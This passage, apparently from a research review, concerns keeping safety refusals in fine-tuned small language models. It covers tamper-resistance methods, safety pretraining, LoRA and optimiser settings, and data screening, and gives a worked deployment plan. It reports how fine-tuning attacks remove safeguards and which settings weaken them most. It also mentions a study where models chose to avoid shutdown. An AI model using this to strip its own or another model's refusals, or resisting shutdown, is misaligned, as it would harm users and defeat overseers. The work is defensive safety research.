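3. Adjust the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would restore less of it, while preserving behaviour on harmless text.
4. Discard the copy and repeat with another simulated attack.

In simplified form, the second stage looks for weights θ that minimise:

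average over attacks a of H(θ after attack a) + λ × R(θ)

H is a loss that is high when the blocked behaviour has returned, R is the loss on harmless text, and λ sets the balance between them. TAR measures harm at the weights an attacker would reach, rather than at θ itself as ordinary safety training does, so it should favour values of θ from which the blocked behaviour is hard to recover.

The TAR paper's abstract reports that adversaries could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of updates. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the full claim as resistance for up to 5,000 updates, in tests against 28 attacks. Most of this evidence is about removing knowledge from a model rather than training it to refuse. The main version of TAR is meant to make a model forget material relevant to weapons by pushing its internal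 states for that material towards random vectors. Tamirisa and colleagues also made a version for refusals but reported only a marginal benefit.

Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR models that were supposed to have lost their knowledge of dangerous biology. On the main test, a set of multiple-choice questions, the protected model initially scored near the 25% expected from guessing. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The published results fell within the range they saw, but the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the score of the model without TAR. An attacker can keep the most successful run, so a typical run overstates the safeguard's strength. Small changes to the attacks also made them succeed more consistently.

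The first TAR model had kept some of the knowledge. Its accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%, without any fine-tuning, when the researchers put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected a mistake in the training data and released a second version, which did not have this weakness but often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

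TAR also damaged abilities that had nothing to do with biology:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

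MMLU, which only requires the model to choose among four options, shows little of the damage. The GSM8K score fell almost to zero because the model often wrote nonsense. Both TAR versions also answered more harmful requests than the original. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that the training made the model forget some of its earlier refusals, as other kinds of fine-tuning can.

They found similar problems with RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal states for harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In two of the repeated settings, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

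Results also varied with the random seed in later work. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer method, BECON. In one setting, RepNoise had harmful scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 across three seeds, while BECON stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. The main results used only the first seed, which favored RepNoise. In another setting, the average scores were almost equal, at 32.7 for RepNoise and 33.4 for BECON, but RepNoise's scores ranged from 9.6 to 46.2.

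Qi, Wei and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims, and compare model safeguards to residential safes. A safe rated TL-15 is certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful even though the expert might succeed with more time or better tools. Similarly, a developer could claim that a model still refuses harmful requests after specified kinds of harmless fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues count that as progress, even if a determined attacker could still remove the model's safeguards.

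### A common test for 21 models

Papers on tamper resistance tend to use different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observed that developers often claim resistance to thousands of harmful updates or more, while outside testers estimate that the best methods withstand several hundred.

Hossain and colleagues applied nine tampering methods, two of which used harmless data, to each of 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and method, an automatic search tried 40 configurations. The researchers kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search could pick a model too damaged to be useful. For example, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% when harmfulness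 was the only criterion.

In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The TAR version reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro even before tampering, compared with 45% for the unprotected model.

The difference between accidental and deliberate weakening was clearest with CRL, a method that trains the model to represent harmful and harmless material differently. After harmless fine-tuning, the average harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After deliberate attacks, both models averaged 0.85. These figures come from a search for the most harmful result, so someone who fine-tunes the model once for an ordinary task may see less damage.

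The researchers also trained seven defences themselves on three 8-billion-parameter models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack, in which only a small share of the fine-tuning data was harmful, after the researchers tuned the defences' settings. A method called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. Under the strong version of the attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82.

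A defence that works against the weak attack could still be useful. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer conversations may include a few harmful ones without noticing, and a defence like Booster might limit the damage. However, the developer would have to tune the defence for each model and check how much it reduces general ability. Tuned defences usually reduced it less than those with default settings, but Booster still lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 percentage points.

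### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues applied this idea by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 updates of deliberate retraining on that subject. Outside testers have not supported a claim nearly as strong for refusals. TamperBench doesn't check the result, because Hossain and colleagues studied only refusal-based safeguards.

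The blog post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that even 10,000 updates to a model of this size would cost only about $200. Its author knows of no rigorous study of how the cost of removing safeguards grows with model size. For a small model, missing knowledge may be more effective at stopping a casual user than at stopping someone with a modest budget and access to the missing material.

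The developer's costs are far higher. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a team that starts from somebody else's pretrained model. *Alignment Pretraining*, which reuses an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as its baseline, estimates that a full training run at this size takes about 20,000 hours of NVIDIA H100 GPU time.

Filtering also works better for some harms than others. A developer can identify and remove specialised technical material, but advice on burglary or harassment draws on everyday knowledge that a useful model needs. Removing material from the training data also doesn't teach a model to refuse questions about it. The model may guess, and a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt or through a search tool. Fine-tuning on harmless data is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge, since the data contains nothing on the subject, but it can still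 remove the model's refusals of other requests.

### Teaching safety during pretraining

Removing all harmful text from pretraining data, instead of just one dangerous subject, can weaken a model's refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, much closer to the size that runs on a phone. They scored web text from 0 for safe to 5 for very harmful, then pretrained models on different mixtures. They instruction-tuned every model on data that included refusals, then fine-tuned each one on GSM8K's math problems and measured how often attacks succeeded.

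| Pretraining data | Attack success after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

A language model produced the rewritten text by turning moderately harmful pages into versions that explain the subject and its risks. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and child about racism. For the refusal data, a model turned the most harmful pages into requests and polite refusals. The moral lessons presented the same cases as educational articles. Each addition lowered the rate, although the size of each drop may depend on the order of the additions.

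The researchers also inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful text, at a rate of 5% of the text's length. When the model writes an answer, a search considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Attack success after fine-tuning was about 8% when the model learned the marker in pretraining, compared with about 30% when the marker was added only during instruction tuning. But whoever runs the model must also use this search, which takes more computing than ordinary generation.

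These results are encouraging for accidental loss of safeguards, but fine-tuning on GSM8K is a gentle test. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, GSM8K barely affected most of the larger models, whereas Alpaca weakened all of them. Maini and colleagues did not report results after training on Alpaca or a similar set of general instructions. The 38.8% for the ordinary model is worrying because that model had seemed safe after instruction tuning. Few such measurements exist for models below 2 billion parameters, and this one fits the suspicion that very small models lose refusals more easily. However, the model's safety training was also simpler than a large company's, which could help explain the result.

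The effect on helpfulness is less clear. On 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained models didn't refuse more often than the ordinary one, but the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied when to introduce safety material, using the same kind of model and data. They trained on 600 billion tokens and introduced the material at the start, after 20%, after 60%, or not at all. Models saw only safe text before the material was introduced. With ordinary generation, introducing it after 20% gave the lowest attack success after fine-tuning on GSM8K. With the special search, introducing it at the start was best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the warning marker meant.

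Introducing safety material early didn't reduce general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2% when the material was included from the start, 36.7% when it was introduced 20% of the way through training, 35.6% when it was introduced 60% of the way through, and 36.1% when there was none. Starting early also slightly reduced over-refusal in ordinary use. A model that starts later sees less safety data in total, so timing and quantity change together. Sam and colleagues note that more safety data didn't always make a model safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

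*Alignment Pretraining* tests how an AI system behaves when it has a choice, such as between accepting shutdown and avoiding it. The researchers added synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that choose well, which made up about 1% of the pretraining data. Before post-training, this model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After both models received the same SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%. The paper reports that the effect also survived harmless fine-tuning. General test scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

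That is evidence that something learned in pretraining can outlast later training, but the test didn't measure refusals. A model whose answers accept shutdown may still write a burglary guide. The researchers also had no positive results against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly more generally.

Their most useful result for a small team may be that the material can be added late. In one comparison, a model trained with it throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for a model that received it only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Half of those tokens were synthetic and half were repeated from earlier data. This extra stage is less than 1% of the full run, and a team can apply it to an existing pretrained model. Nobody seems to have tested whether refusals taught this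 way would last as well.

The evidence on late additions is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews research on adding such documents between pretraining and post-training. One study found that the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. Another found that the effects tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason, and that the documents gave no clear improvement on more realistic tests. A developer who plans to train a small model to reason should therefore test the effect again after that training, before releasing the weights.

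## Fine-tuning a safety-trained model with the least loss

Someone who downloads a small model can't change how it was safety-trained, but when they fine-tune it they choose which weights to update, how large the updates are, what loss to minimise and what data to use. Several useful precautions take almost no extra effort, and some that take much more are no better.

### Which weights to update

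Most people who train only a small set of a model's parameters already use LoRA. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected the settings of 49,982 Hugging Face models trained this way, and 48,007 used LoRA.

LoRA is also safer than full-parameter training, as Guo and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*) all found. After full-parameter training on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 16.0% of the requests in AdvBench, a common test set, compared with 3.7% after LoRA training. The LoRA version scored lower on a set of complicated harmless prompts (73.3%, compared with 80.5%), so it may refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

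Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA with three less common methods. IA³ learns a few vectors that rescale values inside the model. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a string of artificial tokens that goes before the user's prompt. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets of about 20,800 conversations and measured the share of safe answers on the HEx-PHI benchmark.

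LoRA and IA³ usually kept safety steady or improved it. The two prompt-based methods more often reduced it, and P-tuning did so on average in all 11 categories of harm. These two methods don't change the model's weights, but Taraghi and colleagues suggest that the learned tokens change its input so directly that they bypass its safeguards, much as a jailbreak does. IA³ was the most predictable method, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points in its safety changes, compared with 10.9 for P-tuning.

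The improvements are less impressive than they sound. Many came from Mistral, which had plenty of room to improve because it initially gave safe answers only 55% of the time. The results also exclude 29 of the 264 models because they crashed or could no longer hold a conversation. Training on Code-Alpaca instead significantly reduced safety overall.

LoRA alone is not enough to preserve safety, as Cao and colleagues' results with Alpaca show. *RefusalGuard* also reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K's math problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B, one of the few models this small to be tested this way.

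Safe LoRA is a 2024 method that corrects the adapter. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a small patch that projects the LoRA weights of selected layers onto a "safety-aligned subspace". This keeps the part of each update that lies along directions associated with safety training and discards the rest. Those directions come from the difference between the safety-trained and pretrained weights, so the user needs both, and some developers publish only the safety-trained weights.

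In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested Safe LoRA by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on task data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. Safe LoRA cut attack success from 76.7% to 24.4% when the task was mathematics, but only from 78.3% to 72.4% when it was judging whether film reviews were positive. It barely reduced accuracy on the tasks. Safe LoRA might work better if none of the examples were harmful, but they didn't test that.

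### Learning rate, batch size and warm-up

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the safety loss in earlier studies came from poor optimiser settings. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update. Smaller learning rates and larger effective batches kept models safer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Dolly, the best settings cut the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6%. They also raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, attack success fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell slightly.

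They also tested two models of about 3 billion parameters, which is valuable because few results exist at that size. The figures below are attack success rates after training on Dolly. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts. The next few paragraphs explain weight averaging.

| Model | Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
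| Llama-2-7B-Chat | WildJailbreak | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AdvBench | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | WildJailbreak | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | AdvBench | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | WildJailbreak | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

The two small models, Qwen and Phi-3, lost far more safety than Llama under ordinary fine-tuning, and better settings helped them more. Even with those settings, jailbreaks still worked on both about half the time or more. Without scores for the original models, we can't tell how much of that weakness came from fine-tuning. Better settings also lowered Qwen's score on the harmless prompts by almost nine points and Phi-3's by about five.

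Training for longer can make up for a low learning rate. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, more passes over Dolly lowered the attack success rate against Llama from 15.6% to 8.6%, with similar or better scores on MT-Bench. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high however long training lasted. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a similar threshold for harmless examples chosen to weaken safety. Harm rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and it peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20.

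But Taraghi and colleagues found that the learning rate and the number of passes made little difference to safety. This is probably mainly because they trained only small sets of parameters, while Kim and colleagues varied the settings for full-parameter training. Taraghi and colleagues also dropped the models that broke, mostly ones trained at the high learning rate, which would have hidden some of the effect. So the case for gentle settings is strong for full-parameter training and weaker for LoRA.

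Warm-up is another precaution, and it requires no extra compute. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, it prevented most of the safety loss from fine-tuning on SAMSum.

Weight averaging had the lowest AdvBench rates in the table. It keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, changes it like this:

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

The copy starts as the original model and is meant to stay closer to it than the weights in training do. Kim and colleagues got their best balance between safety and performance at η = 0.25. At η = 0.4, attack success fell to zero but the MT-Bench score dropped from 4.46 to 3.29.

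The formula doesn't explain these results. With η at 0.25, the original weights make up 0.25¹⁰ of the average after ten updates, which is less than a millionth, so the averaged copy would be almost identical to the latest weights. If training continued from the averaged copy instead, averaging would only shrink each update by a quarter, much like a slightly lower learning rate. The paper also gives η as 0.1 in its description of the settings. The measured benefit may be real, but implementing the formula as printed may not reproduce it.

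Good settings can reduce the loss of safety but may not eliminate it. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how far a model can improve at a task without losing safety. These limits depend partly on how similar the data are and on the shape of the safety loss function around the original weights. The person fine-tuning the model has little control over that shape.

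### Which objective to train on

SFT is the default for fine-tuning, but it isn't the only option. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives using the same LoRA settings. Three were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The other three are variations on SFT:

- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token meaning "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, and the user supplies the token again when running the model.
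- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave, such as a request for a logical fallacy, to half of the training prompts. The hope is that the model will associate bad behaviour with being asked for it.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in RLHF. (The paper's formula subtracts the penalty, which would reward drifting away, but this is probably a misprint.)

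The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and tested it with five kinds of jailbreak. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, or 125 to 250 examples if a problem and its answer take about 200 tokens, the training objectives hardly differed in safety. From 200,000 tokens on, the differences grew, and attack success rose fastest with SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 examples, ORPO had the lowest attack success at 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the math problems. With inoculation prompting, attack success was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

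Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no extra data, but their GSM8K results, averaged over all amounts of training, don't support this. Attack success averaged 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO, 9.5% for conditional fine-tuning, 10.1% for inoculation prompting and 11.5% for the KL penalty, with margins of error of 1.0 to 1.6 points. Inoculation prompting has a higher average than SFT, so if it is safer after long training, it must have been less safe after shorter training. On the other three datasets (engineering, law and cybersecurity), the six averages were within two points of one another, too close to rank the methods.

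It's also unclear why inoculation prompting should help on harmless data. The method makes most sense when the training answers contain the bad behaviour. GSM8K's answers are correct, so a model trained on requests for a fallacy followed by correct solutions may learn to ignore the requests.

ORPO's advantage over SFT may partly come from its training data. The researchers put unsafe answers on the rejected side of the ORPO and DPO pairs, which gave both methods safety data that SFT didn't have. DPO became less safe anyway, so the data alone can't explain ORPO's result. But a fair comparison would also give SFT some refusals to learn from. Until someone runs that comparison, mixing safety examples into SFT is a simpler way to get what may be the same benefit.

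The KL penalty did better on a separate test of whether the model agreed with narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic statements. Agreement increased after long training with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting, but not with ORPO or the KL penalty. Someone training a model on a large dataset might value that stability even if the method protects refusals no better.

### Mixing in safety examples

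The most direct way to preserve refusals is to keep training the model to refuse. Kim and colleagues did this by adding safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues to the fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 4.8% with Dolly and from 18.5% to 9.8% with Alpaca, and MT-Bench scores barely changed.

Alssum and colleagues treat the problem as one of continual learning, the study of how to train a model on a second task without losing the first. Here the first task is refusing. They adapted several methods:

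- Dark experience replay (DER) stores some harmful requests along with the raw token scores, called logits, that the safety-trained model gave for its refusals. During fine-tuning, it penalises the squared difference between the old scores and the new ones.
- A-GEM compares the gradient for the task with the gradient for some stored safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task's gradient.
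- Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses no safety data. It penalises changes in the model's final internal states on the new task's own examples.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to individual weights in proportion to how much each one mattered for safety.

Suppose A-GEM is correcting a two-dimensional update, where the task's update direction is (3, −1) and the safety direction is (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so the task's update would undo some safety training. A-GEM changes the task's direction to (3, 0), which still makes progress on the task but, for a small step, neither helps nor harms safety.

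The results below are for Llama-2-7B after LoRA training on harmless data. The stored safety examples came to 5% of the task data.

| Method | Attack success after math | Math score | Attack success after coding | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
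| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

DER and A-GEM nearly eliminated the safety loss while lowering task performance by at most three points. But the starting model was unusually fragile. The researchers had safety-trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B themselves, using SFT on 10,000 examples. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GSM8K barely affected the safety of most models trained by large companies, so these methods would probably help a released model less.

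Simply mixing safety examples into the task data did nearly as well as DER in a harder test, where a tenth of the task data was harmful. After math training, attack success was 76.7% with ordinary SFT, 5.8% with mixing and 2.3% with DER. Mixing scored slightly higher than DER on the math problems, 21.4% to 20.8%. Mixing is the better first attempt because it only makes the data file longer, whereas DER needs custom training code.

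Safety data can cause over-refusal here too. In the same test, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary SFT. DER stores only harmful requests, so adding harmless look-alikes with helpful answers might help. LwF seems the better choice if over-refusal matters most and the data are clean. But when the harmful share of the data rose from 10% to 20%, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 55.6% for LwF, while it stayed below 5% for DER.

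A small number of safety examples may be enough. With DER, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50, equal to 1% of the task data, raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

### Screening the task data

Choosing a different dataset can matter more than any training method. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ORCA, another set of instructions and answers. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time after training on 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. The ORCA models also did at least as well on MT-Bench. They note that ORCA resembles safety data slightly more than the other datasets do, but doubt that this explains the difference, because the similarity score was only 0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical.

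Someone who needs a particular dataset can remove its riskiest examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use their "danger direction" to score each example. They calculate the small weight update that the example would cause, measure how far the update points along the danger direction, and subtract how far it points along a safety direction. They first scale the updates to equal length, because short answers would otherwise get misleadingly high scores.

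To test the score, they ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca by it, took five slices of 1,000, from riskiest to safest, and trained a separate model on each slice. They did the same with older ranking methods. The table gives attack success for Dolly.

| Ranking method | Qwen3-8B, riskiest slice | Qwen3-8B, safest slice | Llama 3.1 8B, riskiest slice | Llama 3.1 8B, safest slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
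| Danger minus safety direction | 71.3% | 2.6% | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Reward model's safety score | 59.8% | 5.5% | 67.6% | 20.2% |
| He and colleagues' two-sided gradients | 3.5% | 15.6% | 56.6% | 16.9% |

The ranking by He and colleagues worked well on Llama 2 in their study but did poorly here. On Qwen3 it got the order backwards, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the Alpaca examples it rated safest still led to an attack success rate of 26.7%. Conflicting gradients, at least as this method measures them, are therefore a poor guide to risk in newer models.

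The new score is better but awkward to use, because it requires training one copy of the model on preference pairs and another on thousands of harmful examples, which makes the second copy dangerous. Scores calculated on one model transfer to others, though imperfectly, so one team could publish them for everybody. Llama 3.1 still had an attack success rate of 28.0% after fine-tuning on the examples that scored safest on Qwen3.

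An off-the-shelf reward model is much simpler and did surprisingly well. It rates how safe the answer in each example is, with no extra training. A developer with a large dataset could drop the lowest-rated examples without losing much task performance, provided those examples weren't the ones that taught the task. In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue against scoring examples one at a time. Their method compares the whole dataset with a safe reference set and a harmful one, and aims to bring it closer to the safe set and further from the harmful one.

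### Prompt format

Training examples usually pass through a template that marks the user's turn and may add a system prompt. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues recommended fine-tuning without a safety instruction in the system prompt, then adding one when the model is in use. The idea is that the model doesn't learn to ignore an instruction it never sees during fine-tuning. Their evidence comes from older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the method is worth testing on a current model before relying on it. The only overhead is a few extra tokens in each conversation.

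*LookAhead Tuning* (2025) changes the training prompts in another way, by adding a preview of part of the answer. The method is based on evidence that safety depends heavily on the first few tokens of a response. If the prompt already shows how the answer begins, fine-tuning does less to change how the model starts its responses.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may weaken a model's safety training less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when teaching it mathematics or code. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after SFT.

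They also derive a theoretical explanation from the formula for the optimal model in RLHF. A program that checks arithmetic gives a refusal and a burglary guide the same reward, zero, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. More generally, safety stays constant if an answer's correctness is independent of its safety. But the proof applies only to a model that reaches this optimum. In a real model, an update that improves arithmetic changes weights that refusals also depend on.

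The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Both SFT models had 32 billion parameters and were trained on long reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1. Yi and colleagues had found that distillation from that model weakens refusals. Most of the reinforcement learning models had 7 billion parameters. Some started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts and so had little safety to lose. One version's rate fell to 38.0% after training, which lowered the average.

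The models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct allow a closer comparison. On BeaverTails, the original model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. That rose to 15.7% after reinforcement learning, and to 27.5% and 50.3% in the two SFT models. Reinforcement learning did much less damage than SFT, but its increase of almost six points is still well beyond the margin of error. The researchers tested every model without its usual chat format, so the rates may differ in normal use.

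For a small model, automatic checks are no guarantee, since Lu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model lost refusals while it learned arithmetic with GRPO.

Any advantage of reinforcement learning may come partly from its data. The model trains on answers it wrote itself, which are already likely under its own probabilities and so may need smaller changes to the weights. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also uses the model's own answers but is simpler. The model writes several answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and ordinary SFT trains the model on those. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares this method with GRPO on a counting task for Qwen3-4B, but measures only task performance. Adding a safety test to the comparison would help anyone without the resources for reinforcement learning.

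### A plan for a small model

Suppose a hardware shop wants to use Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to answer customers' questions. The shop has 5,000 example conversations and one graphics card. Its customers ask about locks, solvents and power tools, so the model should refuse dangerous requests without refusing ordinary ones.

| Choice | Plan | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | LoRA at rank 16 | Strong that LoRA is safer than full-parameter training; the rank is only a common value |
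| Optimiser | Learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 64 examples per update, warm-up over the first tenth of training | Strong for full-parameter training, moderate for LoRA |
| Objective | SFT | No alternative is clearly better |
| Safety data | 125 harmful requests with refusals, 125 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers | Strong for adding refusals; moderate for look-alikes, and the even split is a guess |
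| Screening | Remove the conversations that a reward model rates least safe | Moderate, mostly from one study |
| Prompt | No safety instruction in training, one added in use | Weak for current models |

The original Phi-4-mini can write the 250 safety answers, which keeps the refusals in the model's own style, and someone at the shop can check them in an afternoon. The harmless questions that resemble harmful ones should come from the shop's subject, such as how to open a jammed lock on one's own shed.

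If screening removes few conversations, the data come to about 5,250 examples, or 82 updates per pass. Three passes make about 246 updates, with warm-up over the first 25. If these settings are too gentle for the model to learn the task, the shop should add passes before it raises the learning rate, since longer training at a low rate didn't make Llama less safe in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

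If the model still loses too many refusals, DER is a reasonable next step. LoRA makes DER easier to run because switching off the adapter restores the original model, which can then supply the old token scores without a second copy in memory. If the model instead refuses too many harmless questions, the team can add harmless questions that resemble harmful ones to the training data, or try LwF.

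## Testing a fine-tuned model and restoring its safeguards

Careful fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a safe model. The hardware shop still has to test its fine-tuned Phi-4-mini, and the most useful comparison is with the parent model the shop started from.

### Comparing the copy with its parent

The shop should give both models the same prompts under the same conditions and compare:

- harmful compliance
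- over-refusal, including on look-alikes such as those in XSTest
- task ability, on customer questions that the shop left out of the training data and on a general test such as MMLU

Comparing harmful compliance, over-refusal and general ability before and after fine-tuning helps to diagnose the problem. If only harmful compliance rises, fine-tuning has weakened the refusals. If harmful compliance falls but over-refusal rises, the model refuses more often but is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If general ability has also dropped sharply, the damage is broad and a safety repair won't fix it.

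The shop has to run the parent model again, because published scores come from different prompts and judges. It should also test the exact version that customers will use, with the same system prompt. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing at every generation setting that users can change. It also cites experiments in which models that stored each weight in 2 bits were easier to misuse than models that used 4 or 8 bits. That matters for small models, which developers often compress to fit on a phone.

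### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose the copy gives no harmful answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of that result is:

(1 − p)³³⁰

A model that answers 0.9% of harmful requests would get a perfect score on the test about one time in 20. A perfect score therefore rules out only rates above roughly 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

At that rate, 10,000 harmful requests would produce about 90 harmful answers. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need to run about 3,000 prompts with no failures. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask. No public benchmark is such a sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

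### Chance in training and in answering

Two kinds of randomness affect a safety score. The training seed changes the weights, and sampling changes the answers that the same weights produce.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on about 14,600 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a copy after each of five passes over the data. They then tested the copies on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, Llama copies trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending only on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

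The paper calls both starting models instruction-tuned but links to their pretrained versions, so the high rates may not apply to chat models. The spread between runs is the more useful result. When the researchers gave a single model the same requests five times, the scores also varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Seeds matter most to someone choosing between recipes, because if one recipe scores five points better than another after a single run of each, the seed could account for the whole difference. A developer with one finished model can ignore other seeds, but the model's answers can still vary randomly between attempts. In one of the paper's examples, the same model criticised a user for requesting abuse of Asian students on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another.

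A user can also repeat a request until the model answers it. If a model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. A test that samples one answer per prompt will usually miss this risk, so sampling several answers to at least some prompts is worthwhile.

### Incoherent answers and disagreeing judges

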